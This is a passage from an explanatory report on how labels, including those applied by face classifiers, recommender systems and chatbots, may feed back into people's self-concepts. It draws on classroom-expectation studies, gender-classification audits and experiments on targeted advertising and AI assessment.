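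These theories are hard to test because people who receive a label usually differ from those who don't. Florida allows an unusually close comparison because judges there can put a guilty person on probation without formally convicting them of a felony. *The Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos and colleagues, 2007) compared outcomes for 95,919 people. Those formally convicted were more likely to reoffend within two years. But judges chose who avoided conviction, and they may have noticed signs of risk that were missing from the records.

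### The classroom experiments

Rosenthal and Jacobson avoided this problem by assigning labels at random. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they gave an intelligence test to pupils in a Californian elementary school and told teachers that it could identify children who were about to make rapid progress. They then gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the pupils, chosen at random, so any later difference between these pupils and the rest should have come from the teachers' expectations or from chance.

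By the end of the school year, the labelled children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4. Almost all the difference came from the two youngest grades. Labelled first-graders gained 27.4 points against 12.0 for their classmates, and labelled second-graders gained 16.5 against 7.0. Those two grades included only 19 labelled children. In the older grades, the labelled children had no reliable advantage.

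Critics soon objected that the test did not suit such young children. Richard Snow later pointed to five labelled children with implausible scores, including one whose score rose from 17 to 110 and another whose score rose from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappeared.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments in 1984 and found that false information had some effect if teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less, but almost none if they had known them longer. A label seems to matter most to someone who knows little else about the person labelled.

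Jussim and Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005). They concluded that teachers' expectations do change pupils' achievement, but that a difference of one standard deviation in expectations typically changes achievement by only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. At 0.2, a pupil whose teacher had expectations one standard deviation higher would be three points ahead of an equally able pupil on an IQ scale. The effects were more likely to fade over the years than to build up. Expectations predicted achievement largely because teachers had judged their pupils correctly.

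The average may hide larger effects on some groups. Jussim and Harber cite research in which teachers' expectations had much stronger effects on black pupils and pupils from poor families than on others. Few studies have tested this, so they say only that powerful effects may occur among stigmatised groups. If they do, a study of AI labels that reports one average for all users could miss the people the labels affect most.

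### Rankings and scores

A published number can have more influence than a teacher's private opinion because many people act on it at once. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder studied how American law schools responded to their yearly ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Applicants paid attention to small differences in rank, so a school that slipped could attract weaker students, which would hurt its next ranking. The magazine also asked academics and lawyers to rate schools' reputations, and those who knew little about a school could rely on its previous rank.

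Law schools reorganised to suit the magazine's ranking formula. They spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and some moved students with low scores into part-time programmes that the magazine did not count. This later led the magazine to count part-time students too, completing the feedback loop. But law schools have administrators whose job is to watch the rankings, while members of a race or religion do not respond as one organisation.

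*Classification Situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) examines scores that sort individuals, such as credit scores. Lenders once turned away whole classes of people. Credit scoring let them accept many more, but they charge borrowers with low scores more for the same loan. The higher payments can make the loan harder to repay and so keep the score low. Fourcade and Healy argue that such scores now shape people's life chances much as their position in the labour market does. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) extends this argument to machine learning on social media, which Fourcade and Johns think is creating new social rankings. Both works are mainly theoretical, and neither measures whether a score changes how people see themselves.

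### What made labels stick

Labels lasted where they had consequences. Under apartheid, a South African's racial classification decided which school she could attend and whom she could marry, while the children in Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment gained only a teacher's good opinion. Consequences can also give people a reason to defend the category they are placed in. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed removing questions about race from the census. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objected that it needs the data to win voting rights cases.

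A public name also helps, because people can then gather around the label or reject it. In the 1990s a popular bumper sticker in Miami read "Don't call me Hispanic. I'm Cuban." Borrowers whom a lender has privately placed in a risk band cannot publicly reject the label like this, and have no way to find one another.

When members of a group organise, they can change its label as well as preserve it. Gay and lesbian campaigners lobbied the American Psychiatric Association until it stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness. Mexican American organisations first got Mexican Americans counted as white, and a generation later helped create a separate category for them.

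How often a label is repeated also matters. Rosenthal and Jacobson gave the teachers in their study one list of names, while Americans encounter the word "Hispanic" in every census, on school forms and in the news. But repetition does not guarantee that people will adopt a label. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40 per cent of Hispanic adults with two US-born parents most often called themselves just "American".

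## How do AI systems sort people into identity groups?

Most AI systems do not show people the categories they use, whereas the US census and the manual of psychiatric diagnoses print theirs. A system may assign someone to a group by analysing their face, voice or name, by comparing their behaviour with other people's, or by making inferences from what they type to a chatbot. These methods differ in who chooses the categories, how long a label lasts and whether the person could find out about it, all of which affect whether a looping effect could follow.

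### Labelling faces

Explicit labelling starts with a list of categories. To build a gender classifier, developers collect photographs of faces, and annotators mark each one "male" or "female". A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers match the annotators' marks as often as possible. Given a new photograph, the program can return only one of those two labels, often with a score estimating how likely the label is to be right. Developers can build classifiers for voices or first names in the same way, and these are also limited to the labels on their original lists.

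Researchers use the term "automatic gender recognition" for technology that infers gender from faces. It began in academic psychology in the late 1980s, according to the magazine Logic, and researchers suggested in one early paper that it could also be used to test physiognomy, the old idea that a face reveals a person's character.

The people who build image databases decide which labels exist, and they rarely explain their choices. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 face databases in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*. In 33 of them, each image had a gender label, and 15 of those also had race labels. Only four of the 33 came with a description of how annotators decided on gender. The gender labels were usually "male" and "female", but the racial categories varied widely. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", and another had "White", "Asian", "Black"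 and "Indian". A third had seven categories, including "South Asian", and relied on twelve online workers to judge each face. A woman of Indian descent would fit no category in the first database, "Indian" in the second and the broader "South Asian" in the third.

Companies sell classifiers to other businesses, which build them into their own products. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Eight classified gender, and all eight used only two categories. Some treated these as opposites, with scores that added up to 1. For a photograph of a young woman beside a statue, one service gave "feminine" a score of 0.500002 and "masculine" 0.49997, a near tie that a business using only the higher-scoring label would miss.

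The same researchers tested four of the services on 2,450 Instagram photographs that their owners had tagged with a gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3 |
| #man | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 87.3 |
| #transman | 70.5 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 |

The services classified no photographs of non-binary people correctly because they had no correct label for them. One genderqueer user's caption asked people not to call them "girl" or "she", but every service classified the photograph as female. The services did have correct labels for trans men and women, and Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that errors occurred because the training data included few people like them, though they could not inspect it. The hashtags used to judge accuracy are also imperfect, because some trans men tag their photographs simply #man.

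Adding a third gender label would include non-binary people, but a program would still decide from their looks whether the label applied to them. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) tried to build a more inclusive set of training images. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher who had earlier criticised the field for excluding trans people, objected in VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non binary people* (2020) that the researchers still partly treated gender as fixed and visible.

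Other proposals would change what the program describes or who makes the final decision. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that two systems disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man. He and his co-authors would prefer companies to stop labeling gender and use specific labels such as "long hair" instead. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) would keep gender classification but let people correct the result, on the grounds that people determine their own gender.

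Two-category gender labels remain common. Amazon tells developers that its Rekognition service predicts "male" or "female" from appearance and is not designed to determine anyone's gender identity. Amazon recommends the feature for overall statistics, such as the percentage of women among a platform's users. Researchers who study bias use such labels too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes in image generators, used a program called DeepFace to sort 8,100 generated images into "Man" or "Woman". One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48.

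DeepFace can make far more errors on one group than on another. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested classifiers on artificial faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace labelled 68.7 per cent of "happy" female faces as female, but only 11.3 per cent of "unhappy" ones. For InsightFace, the figures were 84.8 and 28.5 per cent. The classifiers may have learned to associate smiling with women, or the generator may have given its unhappy women more masculine features. The test can't separate these explanations.

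Models now do some of the annotators' work, so one model's labels can become another's training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three models to label the people in 3 million sections of images as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three gave the same label for about 2.2 million. The researchers then used labels from these models to train a new classifier of perceived gender, which again left out non-binary people.

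### Grouping people by what they do

A recommender or advertising system can sort people by their behaviour, without images of their faces or labels from annotators. It records what each person does, represents it as a vector (a list of numbers), and treats people with similar vectors alike. Suppose a website counts visits to its pages on sport, cooking and politics. Ana's vector is (4, 0, 2), Ben's is (2, 0, 1) and Cal's is (0, 3, 1).

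A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, the system multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For Ana and Ben this gives 10 / (√20 × √5) = 1, the highest possible value, because they divide their visits in the same proportions, even though Ana visits twice as often. For Ana and Cal the result is 2 / (√20 × √10), or about 0.14. If Ben clicks on an advertisement for football boots, the system will show it to Ana before showing it to Cal.

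Real systems work the same way but use far more numbers. Nobody has to name the group that contains Ana and Ben or decide in advance that it should exist. The group may still be mostly men or mostly women, even if the system has no data on gender.

Companies sometimes name such groups afterwards. The Cosmos Institute essay gives "politico" and "classic movie buff" as examples. Its author found his own labels on a Twitter settings page, which listed AI research, Arsenal Football Club and capybaras. He could delete categories, but the changes didn't last because the platform kept testing new ones on him.

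Advertisers want to reach men or women, so platforms classify users as one or the other even when the users have described themselves differently. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research by Bivens and Haimson on Facebook, which gave users more gender options but still sorted non-binary users into two categories for advertisers.

The media scholar John Cheney-Lippold calls the product of such sorting a "new algorithmic identity", one that algorithms infer from the anonymous traces people leave online. In this kind of system, "female" means that someone's behaviour resembles the pattern the system currently associates with women, whatever the person's body or sense of self. The pattern can change every week as new data arrive, so a person's "gender" can change even if she keeps doing the same things.

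A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that 10 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men visit a weightlifting forum, while 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men visit a recipe site. The system has to label someone who visits both, and starts from even odds. The forum halves the odds that this person is a woman (10/20), and the recipe site triples them (30/10). The odds are now 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent, so the label is "female". (The calculation assumes that, among women and among men, visiting one site makes a person no more or less likely to visit the other.)

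The following week the recipe site runs a series on barbecues, and the share of men who visit it rises to 20 per cent. A visit now multiplies the odds that the user is female by only 1.5. Her overall odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43 per cent, and her label changes to "male" even though her own habits have not changed.

### Inferring traits from conversation

A language model produces each word from the text before it, including the user's messages. If the model has learned that people who write in a certain way tend to get certain answers, a name, dialect or topic can change its reply, even if it never outputs a conclusion about who the user is.

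A chatbot's categories are unusually flexible. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) contrasts chatbots with programs built for one task. A credit-scoring program, for example, represents a person only as a borrower, while a chatbot may treat the same person as a patient in one conversation and as a voter, parent or believer in others. Some chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next. The Cosmos Institute essay warns that a model may mistake these fragments for a deeper understanding of the user.

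*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the set of inferences a language model makes about its user. Researchers can study these inferences by asking a model for them directly. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed personal details from people's chat histories and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer each writer's country, gender and age. On F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Its answers for country and gender usually settled within the first 5 per cent of a user's history.

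The researchers also read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it relied heavily on four stereotypes. It treated technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American and modern interests as a sign of being young. As a result, it classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British. It placed no users over 45 in the right age bracket.

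*DAIQ* (2025) found that AI models assign a gender to a person based on a single question they wrote. The models did so at about the same rate when researchers repeated the test or varied the randomness of the output, which suggests that the guesses come from what the models have learned rather than from chance.

Both studies asked models to guess, so they don't show that models do this during ordinary conversations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for evidence of this inside a model. The researchers gave the model a message from an invented user who liked going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and asked it to fill in a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user. The model wrote "Male" under gender, and the researchers traced the individual units in the network that contributed to the answer. But the fact box had a space for gender, so this test also prompted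 the guess.

Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes could identify a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B with at least 94 per cent accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of the result came from the wording of the conversations by training an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only short sequences of words and letters and no language model.

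| Trait | Probe (per cent correct) | Wording alone | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 25 |
| Gender | 94 | 92 | 50 |
| Education | 96 | 97 | 33 |
| Social class | 97 | 96 | 33 |

The probes predicted users' traits hardly any more accurately than was possible from the wording alone. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with particular traits, and those traits were obvious from the text. Garg concludes that the probes' high accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents its user, though it doesn't rule this out. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

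Testing the models' answers avoids this problem, because a user who gets a different answer is affected whether or not the model contains a detailed picture of her. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) compared models' answers to queries that contained different signs of identity. The models applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. They recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants than for white ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. When older people asked factual questions about politics, the answers were more likely to lean conservative.

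Adjusting an answer to the user's gender is sometimes useful. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) deliberately trained models to act on a user's gender and tested them with questions that had different correct answers for men and women. In a question about daily iron intake, the correct answer was more than 15 milligrams if the user menstruates and about 8 if not. A chatbot that guesses wrong could recommend the wrong amount, and the user would not see that the number depended on a guess.

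### One person, three systems

On International Women's Day in 2019, some train ticket machines in Berlin used automatic gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. The machines photographed customers and lowered the price for those they labeled "female". Customers who knew about the offer could work out their label from what they paid.

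On the train she visits the weightlifting forum and the recipe site from the calculation above. The advertising system labels her "female" and shows her dresses. A week later, after men have started visiting the recipe site for its barbecue recipes, the system labels her "male" and shows her power tools. She isn't told that her label has changed, and she may not notice the difference among all the other advertisements.

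Then she asks a chatbot, in fluent English, to help her fix some code. If the chatbot follows the stereotypes in the study of chat histories, it would classify her as a man and probably as an American. If she then asks how much iron she needs, it may recommend 8 milligrams a day, the standard advice for men.

The three systems give Ngozi different labels because they use different evidence, and nobody has to reconcile the labels. Unlike a racial classification under apartheid, each label affects her only through the system that assigned it.

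### What is new about these labels?

All five elements of Hacking's framework have counterparts in these systems, though some are harder to find than they were in a clinic.

| Element | Face classifier | Recommender or advertising system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A short, fixed list | A position among other users, sometimes with a name | An inference that may never appear in words |
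| People | Anyone in front of the camera | Users whose behaviour the platform records | People who write to the chatbot |
| Institutions | The seller of the classifier and the businesses that install it | Platforms and advertisers | AI companies and services that use their models |
| Knowledge | Annotators' beliefs about how men and women look | Correlations in recorded behaviour | Patterns in the training text, including stereotypes |
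| Experts | Builders of image databases | Engineers and market analysts | Developers who train and adjust the model |

Hidden labels are older than AI. The children in the bare classrooms did not need to know the word "hyperactive" to be affected by it, and lenders rated borrowers in private. AI systems can also use labels that have no name, which is more unusual, and even the company would struggle to say what kind of person such a group contains. These labels can be much more individual than a diagnosis, which puts thousands of patients in one category. A recommender can compare each user with a slightly different set of similar users.

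AI categories can also change faster than psychiatric diagnoses. The diagnosis of multiple personality lasted about two decades before psychiatrists replaced it, whereas an advertising category can change in a week. Psychiatrists had to decide to revise their diagnoses, but a recommender updates its groups automatically from new clicks, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, argue that machine learning keeps identities from changing. In their view, categories shape people's identities, and people change what the categories mean by using them. A machine learning system's categories come from its training data and its purpose, and the people it classifies cannot change them. Such systems usually treat identities as separate categories that stay the same in every setting, and as facts about a person that the system only has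 to discover.

Lu and colleagues give the example of Bob, who records himself as heterosexual in a survey at work but looks only for men on a dating app. A system that combines the two records to find his "real" orientation would miss that he deliberately presents himself differently in each place. They don't think a sliding scale would solve the problem either, since they doubt that any equation could express "how much of a woman" someone is. They suggest asking the members of a community to describe themselves and one another in their own words, and training a model on those descriptions. They have not built such a system, and acknowledge that it would work only for the kinds of people who took part.

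Their argument fits face classifiers best. The commercial services of 2019 used two genders, and so did DeepFace in the 2026 study of image generators. The argument fits recommenders less well, because users' clicks change which behaviour counts as typical of women. But even in recommenders, the categories "male" and "female" stay fixed, and users don't decide what the categories are or what counts as typical of each.

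### Can a label nobody sees start a loop?

An advertising system has classified Ngozi as male without her knowledge, and it shows her ads for power tools. Like the women refugees Khalidi discusses, she could respond to how she is treated without knowing the label, so uptake can begin with her response to the ads.

As Tsou argued, different treatment creates a loop only if many people change in the same direction. A discount on one day of the year is unlikely to change anyone, and a label that flips every week pushes a person first one way and then the other. Because these labels are individual, they also push different people in different directions, since two women with different habits may see quite different things.

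Shared stereotypes could make the treatment more consistent. If chatbots regularly assume that people who ask technical questions are men, they will treat many women in technical work in a similar way, even though each conversation is private. Those women might get the same slightly wrong answers for years. These studies did not test whether such treatment changes how people see themselves.

Changes in the data can also look like a loop when nobody has changed. Suppose 10 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men would click on an advertisement for weights. A system shows it to 1,000 men and 100 women, and records 100 clicks from men and 10 from women. If the system compares only the totals, men will appear ten times as interested, and it will show women even fewer such advertisements. Dividing each group's clicks by the number of people who saw the advertisement would show no difference between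 them.

Knowing about a classification matters most for resisting it. A woman who is tired of advertisements for dresses can ignore them without knowing why they appear. But she can't dispute a label she doesn't know about or find others who share it, and neither can borrowers whom a lender has privately assigned to a risk band. This makes organised resistance difficult.

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that people should be able to inspect and change the categories that AI systems apply to them. This would help Ngozi correct the gender the system had assigned her before she asked about iron. It would also give people new descriptions of themselves to act on, so showing users their labels may start feedback loops that would not have occurred if the labels had stayed hidden.

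## Do algorithmic labels and recommendations change how people see themselves?

Algorithmic labels and recommendations can change how people see themselves, at least briefly, if people know that a system has labelled them and find the label believable. Psychologists call a person's beliefs about what they are like their self-concept, and uptake occurs when a label changes those beliefs. Most of the experiments concern traits such as sophistication or a love of the outdoors. They show that uptake is possible, but not that it happens to a whole identity group.

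### Advertisements as labels

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied behavioural targeting, in which advertisers choose ads for people based on what they have done online. It argued that such an ad acts as an "implied social label". Someone who believes that a company chose an ad after studying her browsing may conclude that the company sees her as sophisticated, even if the ad doesn't say so, and start to see herself that way.

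The idea comes from older research on explicit labels. In a classic study that the three researchers describe in The Conversation, people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to donate again.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of four experiments. In it, 188 college students spent ten minutes online and then saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad reflected their browsing and others that it reflected characteristics such as their age and gender. Students who thought it reflected their browsing were more likely to say that it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more interested in buying a discount coupon.

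The other experiments asked people directly about themselves. These are some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, that Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* reports:

| Advertisement | What people rated | Believed the ad reflected their behaviour | Believed it was untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Likelihood of buying a coupon | 4.18 | 3.56 |
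| Expensive watch | Their own sophistication | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Hot chocolate for indoors, shown to people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy they were | 2.23 | 3.71 |

The watch experiment, with 197 people, tested whether the ad had simply made people think about sophistication. The researchers prompted one group to think about sophistication before seeing the ad, without telling them it was targeted. This group averaged 4.54, much closer to the untargeted group's 4.36 than to the targeted group's 5.15. Believing the ad was a judgement about them seems to have mattered more than thinking about the trait.

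The speaker ad had the smallest effect, about a quarter of a point, but people who believed that the ad reflected their behaviour were also more likely to donate to an environmental cause.

The hot chocolate experiment tested whether the label had to be plausible. The researchers asked 269 adults about their interest in outdoor pursuits, then showed them an ad that associated the drink with either the outdoors or the indoors. The outdoor version had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities, even when they believed the ad reflected their behaviour. But the indoor version made people with little interest in the outdoors see themselves as even less outdoorsy. The label exaggerated an existing difference, and this kind of stabilising feedback could harden a group if it happened repeatedly to many members.

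These effects also depended on people knowing about the targeting. Advertisers often mark such ads with a small blue triangle, but surveys at the time suggested that few people knew what it meant, according to Ohio State University. Most people who see a targeted ad may therefore not treat it as a judgement about them. Ads for power tools would probably not make Ngozi feel more masculine, because she did not know her label. The ads might still lead her to take up carpentry, but these experiments did not test that kind of change.

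### Why did targeting by age and gender have no effect?

Students who thought the restaurant had targeted them by characteristics such as age and gender gave the coupon an average of 3.39, no higher than the 3.56 from students who thought the ad was untargeted. A likely explanation is that people learn nothing new about themselves from such an ad. A young woman already knows her age and gender, and she knows the company would have sent the ad to millions of others. An ad that seems based on her own choices gives her information about herself in particular.

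This suggests that a system is less likely to change a woman's self-concept by telling her "women like this" than by telling her "you like this". But this is one experiment, and its reported outcome was interest in a coupon. Sophisticated taste in food is not a strong stereotype of either sex, so an ad that told women they were caring, or men that they were good with machines, might have had a different effect.

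Some people may reject a demographic label because they resent it. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of Band-Aid ads from 1 to 9. The average was 6.99 when the ads were for a general audience and 6.24 when participants learned that the advertiser was targeting only Black consumers, with designs it thought they would prefer. The experiment did not measure how participants saw themselves, but people who think a label is unfair have a reason to resist it.

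Personal labels could still change a group if more women than men receive them. Suppose that an ad for a nursing course reaches 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, all of whom believe that it reflects their own behaviour. If it raises each recipient's view of how caring they are by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, the average rises by 0.18 points among women and 0.06 among men. The gap between them grows by 0.12 points, although nobody has received a label that mentions gender. (The numbers are invented, but the effect on each person is close to that of the speaker ad.)

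Ads can reach men and women unequally even when the advertiser doesn't ask for it. The University of Utah describes research in which changing the word "responsible" to "irresponsible" in an ad made a platform more likely to deliver it to women. Consumers often clicked on these biased ads, which gave the algorithm more evidence for its bias. However, people can click on an ad without changing how they see themselves.

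### Unflattering ads and career advice

A later experiment only partly supported Summers and colleagues. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, asked students for their Instagram data, supposedly so that a new system could choose ads for them, but deleted the data at once. One group saw no ads. The other students saw one of two ads for ClassPass, an app for booking fitness classes. One ad encouraged them to keep up their workouts during the pandemic, and the other told them not to be lazy and to put down the chips. Petro told some of these students that the system had matched the ad to their data, and others that it had failed and picked the ad at random.

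Afterwards, all 120 students rated their satisfaction with their own appearance on a scale from 1 to 4. These were the averages:

| Advertisement | "Matched to your data" | "Picked at random" |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Unflattering | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| None | 2.35 (one group) | |

The flattering ad made almost no difference. This part of the study most resembles the earlier experiments, so the result counts against their findings to some extent. But the ad implied that students were active, while the study measured how they felt about their looks, and people can come to see themselves as more active without feeling differently about their looks.

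Among students who saw the unflattering ad, those told that it matched their data were much less satisfied with their appearance than those told it was random, by about 0.85 standard deviations. This difference is hard to interpret. None of the four groups that saw ads differed reliably from the group that saw none. Students told that the unflattering ad matched their data also did not rate it as more personalised, so they may not have believed the explanation. Each group had only about two dozen people, and more than half of the students who started the study never supplied their data.

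Petro also describes a 2018 study by French that comes closer to studying an identity group. French asked women for their Facebook data and gave them career recommendations that appeared to be based on it. The recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves, especially those who thought the recommendation reflected something about them, such as their interests or values, rather than chance or how the system worked. Petro did not find this pattern in the planned analysis of her own study.

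Career advice could matter more than restaurant ads because some job boards recommend lower-paid jobs to women than to men with matching profiles. If a woman takes these recommendations as evidence of what suits her, her applications may seem to confirm the stereotype. French's study supports the change in self-perception but does not show that women went on to choose different careers.

### When the reading is wrong

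Summers and colleagues found that an ad had to fit people's behaviour at least roughly, but people sometimes accept false statements about their personalities. The New Republic describes a 2002 Japanese study in which people took bogus personality tests. When the researchers told them they had a trait such as extroversion, they tended to believe it and then behaved accordingly.

False information can also change how people answer a real test. In *Misinformation Alters Personality Assessment Scores*, Shapland and Pezdek (2023) ran two experiments in which people took a personality test and then saw feedback that misreported their answers as higher or lower. When they took the test again, their scores moved in the direction of the feedback. According to Shapland's longer account, the two tests were 48 hours apart, so the effect lasted at least that long. Participants may have come to see themselves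 differently, or they may have misremembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent.

People may also give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If researchers tell someone she is outgoing and then ask how outgoing she is, she can guess their purpose fairly easily. Brotzeller, whose dissertation concerns feedback that contradicts people's views of themselves, treats demand effects as a rival explanation that researchers need to test. But she and her colleagues found that people changed their self-concept after reflecting on such feedback, so demand effects may not be the whole explanation.

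Unlike these studies, *Navigating AI Fallibility* (Wang, Anyi and colleagues, 2024) presented the feedback as coming from AI. The researchers told students that an AI agent called SAMI would read their self-introductions, infer their personalities and match them with teammates. There was no working AI, and the researchers wrote the inferences using a personality test that each student had taken at least a week earlier. Half of the students in the interviews received statements that agreed with their own answers, and the other half received ones that contradicted them.

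Some students who received false descriptions of themselves from an AI called SAMI trusted the descriptions too much or found reasons why they might be true. Others forgave the mistakes. Researchers interviewed 20 students and then ran a survey experiment with 198. In the experiment, students' knowledge of AI affected how much their trust in SAMI changed. The researchers measured opinions of the AI but did not test whether students came to see themselves as SAMI described them.

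Something similar happens with real advertising profiles. In interviews by Hautea and colleagues, cited by Petro, people looked at the interests that Google or Facebook had assigned to them. When an interest surprised them, they often assumed they must have done something online to cause it, even if they could not remember what. Eslami and colleagues found that many people tried to justify the platforms' mistakes. This habit could make a false label seem plausible, which would help it meet the condition that Summers and colleagues identified.

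### Performing for an AI assessor

People may also change their behaviour because they want something from the system. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people present themselves when they believe that AI will assess them. The hypothesis was that people would emphasise analytical thinking and play down intuition, because many believe that AI rates analytical people more highly.

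In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82) than those who expected a human. Each difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium.

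Other studies involved real consequences. Freelancers who applied for a job on the platform Upwork described themselves as slightly more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In another study, 1,789 people applied to join a paid research pool by ranking eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher, but the effect was small.

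Another experiment, with two stages at least four days apart, gives the best evidence that this was strategic. In the first stage, participants who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected AI. In the second stage, people described themselves as more analytical when they switched from a human to an AI assessor, and less analytical when they switched from AI to a human. If the first assessment had changed their self-concept, the change should have carried over to the second.

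The effect also depended on which traits people thought AI assessment favored. The researchers asked some participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants then ranked their analytical attributes even lower than people who expected a human assessor did. A few minutes of writing could easily have changed their idea of what would get them selected, but probably didn't change their personalities.

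Strategic behaviour can still affect later stages of a loop, as it may have done when patients with schizophrenia stopped reporting voices. A hiring model trained on these applications would learn from how people presented themselves, whether or not they were sincere. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer required an analytical score above 6, 27 per cent of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), they warn that candidates may present a "more homogeneous version of themselves".

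If members of an identity group expect AI to reward certain traits, they could present themselves in ways that go against a stereotype. For example, a common stereotype is that women are intuitive and men are analytical. If women emphasise analysis in their applications because they expect AI to reward it, their applications will fit that stereotype less, even if the way they see themselves hasn't changed.

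People can also come to believe the way they present themselves. Petro describes an experiment by Schlenker and colleagues in which people prepared to present themselves in a certain way at an interview. They came to see themselves that way, but only if they believed the interview would really happen. Walther and colleagues found that people who had presented themselves as having a trait were more likely to believe they had it after receiving feedback that confirmed it, and that feedback from a computer could also have this effect. Someone who applies for dozens of jobs as an analytical person, and gets one, might eventually believe the description, but Goergen and colleagues did not follow their participants long enough to find out.

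### What TikTok users describe

Most of these experiments expose people to a label once, but a recommender may select what someone watches every day for years. Interviews are one way to study that longer experience. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, chooses short videos for each user based largely on how they responded to earlier ones.

Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 TikTok users for *The Algorithmic Crystal* and compared the feed to a crystal because users felt that it reflected many sides of them and changed as they did. Users also recognised parts of themselves in the strangers who appeared in the videos. Hacking thought that a new kind of person needs a description and examples of how to live by it, and these videos could provide both to someone who has never met another person with the same identity.

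In *For You, or For "You"?*, Simpson and Semaan (2021) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users. The feed helped them explore and affirm their identities, but it also showed them material that violated those identities. A feed could therefore make someone feel they belong to a group while showing them a picture of it that they reject.

Users do not always accept the system's picture of them. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users, some of whom deliberately changed their behaviour on the app so that their feed would match how they saw themselves. Participants also believed that TikTok suppressed content related to marginalised identities, including those based on race, disability, body size and sexuality, and some acted to counter this. The interviews cannot show whether the suppression occurred.

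Deliberately retraining a recommendation system is almost the opposite of accepting its labels. If a lesbian user skips videos about heterosexual dating until they stop appearing, she changes the system's data about her without changing how she sees herself. Researchers who saw only the data might think she had changed.

Interviews cannot establish how often a feed changes people or whether it causes the changes they describe. Suppose a woman says she realised she was bisexual after months of seeing videos by bisexual women. The videos may have given her a description she had lacked, or she may already have been wondering and watched those videos for longer, so the system showed her more. Her account would sound much the same either way. Interviews may also overstate how much people resist, since people notice a feed that misjudges them more easily than one that changes them gradually.

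### Feeds and self-diagnosis

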